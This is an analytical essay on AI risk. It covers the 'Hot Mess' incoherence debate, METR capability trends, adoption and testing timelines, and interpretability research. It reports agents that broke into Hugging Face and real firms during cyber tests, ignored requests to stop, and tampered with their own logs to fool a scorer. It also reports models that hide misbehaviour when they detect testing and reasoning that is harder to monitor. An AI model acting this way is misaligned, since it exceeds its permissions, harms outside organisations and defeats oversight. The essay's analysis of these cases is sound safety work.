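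Longer time horizons in METR's tests are compatible with the “Hot Mess” paper's finding, though a reader who commented on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* found the premise ridiculous because developers are competing to keep agents coherent over longer tasks. If the model that answered 98 and 114 improves and now answers 98 and 104, its error falls from 100 to 10 while its incoherence rises from 0.64 to 0.9. The model is much more useful, but its remaining error is mostly erratic.

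Another objection, in *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper*, is that the main experiment shows only an association between reasoning length and incoherence and leaves other explanations open. Comparing long and short answers to the same question rules out the most obvious one, but it cannot show that longer reasoning causes the incoherence. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

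Bias is also a poor measure of whether a system has the wrong goal. Epic's first sepsis tool repeatedly made the same mistake, but nobody would say it was pursuing a goal.

The study's most important limit, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that its tasks rewarded the model for giving the right answer, which was practically the same goal that people had in mind. They expect that if developers specify the goal badly, the resulting bias will account for most of the error as models improve, because the other errors will shrink and it will not. Russell is worried about that case. The study is decent evidence that models from 2025 failed erratically on long, hard tasks with clear goals, but it provides very little evidence about capable agents whose training has rewarded the wrong thing.

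### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back hidden data as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions.

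Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

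The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. The following week, they took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says no customer data was affected.

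#### What the agents were after

These agents write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators could read it for motives. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in how the test would score them and 89 as interested in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, with scoring the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, but they also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

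The agents gained nothing by attacking another company. Most of those on the message board had already worked out the hidden data without breaking into the software. The paper about the test had led them to expect that the scorer would reject data obtained this way, but OpenAI's version did not check for it. They could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One withdrew for that reason. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would be manipulative, although the agents were already using systems they had broken into. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only three to six that considered it.

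Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions, and at least a fifth showed interest in doing so. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

#### Bias or variance

Nobody has calculated the bias and variance of this episode, and the agents were not independent, since they read one another's messages. Still, both kinds of failure are visible. OpenAI wrote that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. One agent predicted a wave of system restarts based on two earlier waves and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the next restarts came much later than predicted.

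The general direction was far from random, however. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in for similar reasons, and most kept going when those reasons were weak. OpenAI traced some of this to training. Attempts to cheat by probing the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training then reinforced them. Developers wanted agents that solve problems, but the training rewarded passing the test. This fits Russell's idea of a badly specified objective well, although the objective was only a test score and the agents pursued it clumsily.

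Variance may have mattered most at the start. When tens of thousands of agents run for days, one of them is likely to do something very unusual. In an ordinary test, that behavior would end with the agent's run, but here the message board preserved it, and agents with the same tendencies built on it.

#### What people got wrong

OpenAI's staff could have stopped this earlier. In late May one team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. They fixed part of the problem, wiped the board as a side effect, and let the tests resume. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI paused some of its work on new models afterwards and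 conceded that early signals could have led to a faster response, Axios reported.

The test was also badly suited to agents that rarely give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken in the intended way. The agents had no safe way to report that a task was impossible.

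OpenAI nevertheless called the incident a failure of alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) as much as a failure of security, according to CyberScoop. That seems fair, since better security would have contained the agents without changing what they tried to do.

The independent report has weaknesses too. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential information. They had about 1,300 very long records to read and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

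### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes these runs, which affected three organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

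In each case the model had to find a hidden piece of data by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the firm hosting the tests, had misunderstood each other and left the connection open. Nobody had checked the connection beforehand or watched the runs as they happened.

The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

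| Model | What it did | Response to the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took passwords and reached several hundred rows of data at a company with the same name as the fictional one | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was not |
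| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then took the computers' 2026 date as evidence that the environment was staged. To publish the package, it needed an account, which required an e-mail address, which at first seemed to require a telephone number. It tried and failed to get money for a number, then found an e-mail provider that did not ask for one. Anthropic thought a human participant would probably have realised by this point that the exercise had gone beyond a test.

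Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). The false instructions and the open connection support that judgement. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model worked out the truth and carried on. Anthropic is also judging its own models, although it was discussing an outside review with METR.

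Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how likely a model would be to attack a real company if it could, because many of the runs may have had no open connection. It doesn't measure the risk in ordinary use either, because the models had been told to break into something and lacked the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, which Anthropic says would have blocked the attacks.

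### How the two faults combine

The agents in both cases were skilled at computer tasks but poor at judging what they were allowed to do. OpenAI's agents misread how the test would score them and treated an impossible task as a reason to go further. Mythos 5 acted on a false belief about where it was and solved one practical problem after another. A weaker agent with the same misunderstanding would probably have got stuck at the first obstacle. A capable agent that better understood its limits would have stopped, as Anthropic's research model eventually did.

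Better judgement may not be enough to make AI agents safer. Suppose an agent oversteps its limits in one task in 100 and does $1,000 of damage each time. The expected damage is $10 a task. If its successor oversteps in only one task in 1,000 but does $1 million of damage each time, the expected damage rises to $1,000 a task. To keep expected damage from rising, judgement has to improve at least as fast as the ability to do damage, or the operator has to restrict what the agent can reach.

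Most of the apparent conflict in the runaway-train argument disappears if "crude" describes how poorly a system understands its instructions and situation, and "capable" describes what it can do. The worst results come when a system can do a lot but understands little. Domingos is right that a system can do great harm without being intelligent, since people can give even a simple program too much authority. But a capable agent can also gain access that nobody gave it, so the people who decide what it may do can no longer assume that their decisions limit the damage.

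It is still unclear whether newer models judge their limits better. In Anthropic's incidents, only the newest of the three models stopped, and by then it had already broken into a company. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. At OpenAI, a new research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 percent. Outsiders don't know how many agents of each kind OpenAI had started, so they can't tell which model was more likely to join.

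## How fast AI improves and how fast it spreads

AI can accelerate in three ways: systems can become more capable, more people and firms can use them, or users can hand over more consequential decisions to them. These can happen separately. For example, a company can release a model twice as capable as its last one while most firms work as before. The claim that AI use spreads faster than problems are corrected is about adoption and delegation, but people often support it with charts of capability gains.

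### How METR measures growth

METR's time horizon, which an earlier section used to compare success rates of 50 and 80 percent, is also a leading measure of how quickly AI improves. The people whose working times METR records are professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts as the length of a task. The curve it fits for each AI model is logistic:

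P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's estimated chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is its 50 percent horizon (the task length at which P is one half), and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 has horizons of about 12 hours at 50 percent and 70 minutes at 80 percent, which imply that b is about 0.6. Its chance on a 24-hour task would therefore be about 40 percent, only ten points lower than on a 12-hour task.

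A 12-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The professionals start each task without background, like new employees, so someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and works out how long the horizon takes to double. METR published these estimates in January 2026, with confidence intervals in brackets where it gave them:

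| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger suite | Growth per year, larger suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The fastest rate is also the least certain, because it depends on fewer than a dozen leading models. The choice of tasks also affects the rate. The larger suite lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20 percent.

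### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and for 26 of those METR estimated the time instead of measuring it. If a model solves nearly all of them, there are too few failures to show where its limit lies.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the best model would have a 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and she decided that her forecast had been much too low, although she didn't take the exact number literally. She gives the 95 percent interval for the estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the top of that range is more than a year of progress ahead of the bottom.

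Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the horizons more than the trend. If every task really took half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in a LessWrong forum post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual difference between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, which could distort the doubling time as well, but this has not been tested.

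The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the fast growth in those years may come from the scale rather than the models.

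### Whether the growth is accelerating

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially. If a one-hour horizon doubles every four months, it reaches eight hours after one year and 64 hours after two. The second year adds 56 hours, compared with seven in the first, but the growth rate is the same. Growth accelerates in the stricter sense only if the doubling time gets shorter.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that the length of software tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though it noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the growth much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity by a fixed date. It also saw no sign of growth slowing.

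The research group Epoch AI found a similar change with a different measure. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, which lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives Epoch's later estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. Growth seems to have sped up once and then stayed roughly steady.

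The two measures agree fairly well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on Epoch's index corresponds to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and the earlier rate of about eight points a year means one every 7.5 months. But the rule is based on models that METR has tested, so this is not an independent check.

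### A possible second speed-up

Newer evidence suggests that progress has sped up again, at least at Anthropic. Researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, the company's own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it.

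Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said the exact amount was hard to determine. Naam objects that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

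Anthropic's released models don't settle the question. The blogger TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that they could show a single jump at the Mythos model rather than a lasting change of rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. OpenAI's version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about a sixth faster than Epoch's 14. The case for a second speed-up is therefore fairly good for Anthropic but weak for the whole industry.

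*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's 20 November 2026 update to its time-horizon tests, which now include longer and more open-ended tasks. Growth was still exponential on tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models designed new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

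Ordinary assignments are also harder for AI than METR's software tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached a 50 percent horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from test scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

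Experts may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR times, which explains part of that gap. Naam also argues that agents' horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than forecasters expected. Even so, OpenAI's figure of 46 percent was double the 23 percent it estimated for March. The company warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

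### How many people and firms use AI

OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its release. American firms have adopted AI more slowly. When the Census Bureau asked them whether they used AI, about 18 percent said yes in November 2025, and about 22 percent said yes to the same question in July 2026. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, AI would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms, though adoption rarely grows at a constant rate.

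Large companies are further ahead in adopting AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. The Census figure is lower partly because most American firms are small and it counts every firm equally, regardless of size.

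Counts of users also don't show how much they use AI. A study cited in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Averaged over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week. The share has probably risen since.

### How much people delegate

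Adoption surveys rarely distinguish between a person who has a chatbot polish an email but still decides whether to send it and a company that lets an agent decide whether to issue refunds. As a result, the most detailed figures on delegation come from AI companies.

Agent work per researcher at OpenAI rose from half an eight-hour working day each day to 5.7 working days, according to iXBT. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at public prices, 62 percent more than in September.

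AI agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run trained models. Some of their work looks finished but contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

Spending on agents at OpenAI rose by more than half in a month, while the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double. This suggests that delegation can grow faster than reliability. But spending is an imperfect measure of delegation, since a researcher may run 16 agents and still make every important decision. Staff told OpenAI that most of the key ideas behind its recent models had come from people.

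### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the strongest case that AI will spread slowly. It separates inventing new methods from developing products, and both from changing how people and organisations work. That last step usually takes decades. Electricity did not clearly raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise the work.

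Narayanan and Kapoor argue that unreliability itself slows the spread of AI in consequential work. A hospital, for example, tests a system before trusting it, so a crude system fails and never gets enough authority to do great harm. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because testers can't anticipate every condition a more complex model will be used under.

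Expensive mistakes also slow learning. A chess program can play itself for a few hours and learn from every loss, but a company can't train a self-driving car by letting it crash. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so developers may have to learn how to apply AI separately in each industry, or even each firm.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the first premise of the runaway-train argument weakens the third, because cruder AI systems spread more slowly to the places where they could do the most harm. Faster invention would also matter less than it seems, since the benefits and risks would come mainly from deployment.

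This brake has sometimes failed, as it did with Epic's sepsis tool. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations that its developers had apparently not expected. They note that the chatbot's work was not highly consequential, and they want governments to regulate new uses that are. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices to which automated trading was thought to have contributed. The crash led to new circuit breakers, which were not in place beforehand.

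### Where the brake does not reach

Testing holds a system back only if somebody has to approve it before use. A hospital buys a sepsis tool through a formal process, but a nurse can open a chatbot on her phone without approval. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78 percent of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. Microsoft sells AI products and owns LinkedIn, so it has an interest in making AI look popular. But there is evidence beyond the survey, such as Samsung's decision to ban chatbots in 2023 only after its engineers had pasted confidential code into ChatGPT.

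A supplier's upgrade can also give a firm more capable AI without the firm making a new decision to adopt it. Suppose a firm starts using a chatbot in 2024, and two years later the supplier adds an agent that can edit the firm's files. An adoption survey would count the firm as one user in both years, although the software can now do much more damage. The number of firms using AI can therefore rise slowly while what they entrust to it grows quickly.

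AI companies use models internally before releasing them. METR found that Anthropic had three internal models that had finished training between July and October 2026. The Indian Express reported that staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This estimate came from an informal poll and is probably too high, but it suggests heavy use. Companies don't need customers to approve a model before using it internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a slower public release would not have prevented the attack. The attack is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risk comes mainly from deployment.

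Software firms also face fewer formal checks than hospitals. A team can install a coding agent in an afternoon, test its output automatically and undo many of its mistakes. That makes fast adoption sensible, but the same agent may have access to a live database, as Replit's did. Average adoption across all firms is therefore a poor measure of the danger, because agents could be rare in the economy as a whole but common among the people who run its computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for fields such as driving, where somebody has to prove a system safe before using it widely, and weakest for software.

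### How long testers get

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into one week. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

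Automation doesn't remove all the delays. METR runs each model about 1,000 times on its tasks. The runs should take about a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated.

Results from outside evaluators may therefore arrive after the public has started using a model. METR (2025) assessed GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before their release. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had been public for 11 weeks when METR added its time horizon in February 2026, and in August 2026 METR still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

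Longer tests would have a different drawback, because newer models could overtake the tested model before the test ends. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If horizons double every four months, the best model's horizon grows almost threefold during a six-month test.

The same thing happened when METR examined Anthropic's internal models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models that the company had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from these models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. By the time METR published the review on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

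## What is not understood about AI systems, and when that matters

More time for testing helps only if testers know what to look for. The fourth premise of the runaway-train argument is that they don't, because developers cannot explain why their systems behave as they do. But "poorly understood" can mean several things. Nobody can fully explain how a large model arrives at a particular answer, predict with certainty how it will behave in conditions its testers never tried, or say what happens to a society when hundreds of millions of people use such systems every week.

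Closing one of these gaps doesn't close the others. Epic's first sepsis tool simply added up weighted measurements, but it did much worse in Michigan than Epic had reported. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades with a fair idea of what it would do and no idea how it did it. The gaps also require different evidence. Researchers have to experiment on the inside of a model to explain its mechanism, test it under the conditions of real use to predict its behaviour, and compare groups of people who use it with groups who don't to learn its effect on society.

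### Reading a trained network

A language model learns by predicting missing words. Given "The dog chased the", it may predict "tree" when the next word was "car", and the training program then adjusts the model's numbers to make "car" more likely. After very many adjustments like this, the model writes fluently, but nobody has decided what any of the numbers stands for. A concept usually involves many numbers, each of which usually plays a part in many other concepts. Developers can look up every number, but that doesn't explain what the model does.

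As the model reads, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and each of its layers updates the list. After the last layer, a fixed table converts the list into a score for every possible next token. The lists in the middle layers have no such ready translation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built one for Anthropic's Claude models, which they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ they calculated:

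J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first list would alter the second. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts to remove effects specific to one text. They then multiplied a middle layer's list by J_ℓ and applied the model's own output table to rank the words the model was inclined to output, either immediately or later.

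Some of these words never appear in the model's answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it did so. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such words to the few thoughts a person can describe, as opposed to the unnoticed processing that controls breathing and posture.

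A word in the lens might be a by-product with no effect on what the model does, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether removing words changed its behaviour. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short reflections on principles such as honesty when someone interrupted its work. Then they gave it 27 records in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead, and asked for a progress summary without asking it to reflect. They scored the summaries from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers deleted the components for 176 words about ethics and reflection from the trained model's internal state, the score rose to 0.22. The same deletion made no difference to the model without this training. In a second test, of deceptive role-play, deletion undid only part of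 the improvement.

The most important finding for safety is that models sometimes detect that they are being tested. During some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed these words, the model showed harmful behaviour it had otherwise concealed. The lens also worked on two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. In one, trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

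The lens misses a lot, however. It can show only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" (an attack hidden in text that a model reads) appears as two separate words. A researcher who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" can't tell how the model has connected them. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unintelligible, and some readings elsewhere make no sense. Well-practised behaviour can also bypass the part of the model that the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit might do so too, and they don't claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient. So although a suspicious reading is a good reason to investigate a model, finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe.

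Other tools have different weaknesses. A probe tests for one concept that the researcher chose beforehand, and may find information that the model stores but never uses. Tools that describe a model's internal state in whole sentences can express more, but their descriptions are sometimes false. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, so outsiders can check the method, though most of the main results concern Anthropic's closed models.

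Researchers could claim to understand a model's mechanism if they could correctly predict from its internals how it would behave in untested situations. No published method comes close to this for a large model.

### Reading what a model writes about itself

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read that far more easily than lists of numbers. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on this reasoning to work out what OpenAI's agents were trying to achieve.

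Written reasoning has since become a less dependable guide. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, so it concerns what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI said that it took the trend seriously and that developers need ways to check models beyond reading their reasoning.

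OpenAI also rated Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitors that raised those flags relied partly on written reasoning, a model that revealed less would receive fewer flags without behaving any better. But in tests of browsing and office work, Astra was also less likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting data or making unauthorised payments, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real.

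Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model passes its internal lists through the same layers several times before it writes a word. This lets the model do more of its work without leaving a written trace. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the precedent alarmed them more than Astra itself, because other companies might take the design further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

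Some people think none of this inspection is necessary. An article from Warwick Business School points out that we trust other people without understanding their neurons, because they can justify themselves, respond to criticism and behave consistently. On this view, a model that does the same deserves similar trust.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, and then started its reply for it with the option it had rejected. The lens showed a strong "BUT", yet in 88 percent of cases the model argued for the rejected option, and it never argued for the one it had chosen. A fluent justification is therefore poor evidence of how a model reached its position. People also invent reasons after the fact, but we have had much longer to learn when they do.

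### Behaviour in new conditions

Even a model with readable reasoning may encounter a situation unlike anything in its training. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) argues that this is why machine learning does not suit safety-critical work, where a failure could injure people or damage the environment. Engineers in such fields expect a guarantee that a system will be accurate enough for its purpose and always produce the same output from the same input, so that it can run without regular human intervention.

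Deep learning (training networks with many layers) has no established theory that predicts how well a model will handle cases unlike those it learned from, whereas an engineer can calculate the load a bridge will carry before anyone drives across it. Test results for a model are therefore a reliable guide only to conditions like those of the test.

A 2025 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described the gap between 95 and 99.99999999 percent safety as "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". A system at the lower level fails once in 20 uses, and one at the higher level fails once in 10 billion. Confirming the higher level with 95 percent confidence by testing alone would take about 30 billion runs without a failure. Those runs would also have to resemble real use, including events nobody had thought of.

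Waymo faced such an event in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. A number of its cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on, and the company suspended service for the day. Carchidi thinks so many cars failed at once that the remote staff who help them were overwhelmed. The company's long driving record was good evidence about ordinary streets, where cars rarely all need help at once.

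Carchidi proposes combining machine learning with symbolic AI, in which people write the rules by hand. He cites a 2024 test in which AI systems had to plan how to stack blocks. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the standard problems, but only 37.3 percent of an altered, randomised set and 23.6 percent of problems that needed at least 20 steps. A symbolic program called Fast Downward solved every problem in every version, faster and more cheaply.

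The scores for o1-preview are weak evidence about current models, but the symbolic program has a further advantage, which is that its method guarantees correct plans if the problem is described accurately. Its proof that a stack of blocks is in the right order doesn't hold if a camera has misidentified the blocks. In cars and hospitals, identifying what is there is a far more common difficulty than proving that a plan is correct. Carchidi concedes that symbolic systems break down outside the knowledge people have given them. A hybrid could guarantee some parts of a task while leaving perception to a learned model without guarantees.

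A guarantee may also be the wrong standard. Human drivers offer none, and Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. A good record can be enough, even without a theory of how the system works, if the system only has to do better than what it replaces, but not if it has to meet the standard for a nuclear plant. Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers seems reasonable because most crashes injure only a few people. The same kind of comparison is much less reassuring where one failure could kill thousands.

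Mary Cummings, a defence analyst whom Carchidi cites, criticises developers for putting generative AI into wide use before learning its limits. She argues that drones went through 30 years of military research and development before wide use, whereas generative AI went through none. On the US Department of Defense's nine-level scale of technology readiness, she says, generative AI skipped levels four to six, at which engineers test a working design in increasingly realistic settings and learn its limits from early failures.

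### Rudin's alternative

Rudin, who compared AI to a runaway train, would use models that people can read wherever possible, to avoid the problem of not knowing how a model works. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objected to the usual practice of building an opaque model and then a second, simpler one to explain it. If the explanation agrees with the original model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and nobody can tell which one. An explanation that agreed every time would make the original model unnecessary.

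Rudin defines a black box as a formula that is either too complicated to understand or proprietary. An interpretable model is constrained, in ways suited to its field, so that its calculations are easier to follow. In a lecture, Rudin (2021) described the case of Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner who lost his chance of parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending. If the score had come from a short list of factors and points, he or his lawyer could have added it up and found the mistake. Iris Howley, a computer scientist quoted in MIT Technology Review, says people need the power to reject an automated decision. Statistics cannot give them this power, because a prisoner with a wrong score can't prove the error by citing a program's accuracy, even if it is right for 99 prisoners in 100.

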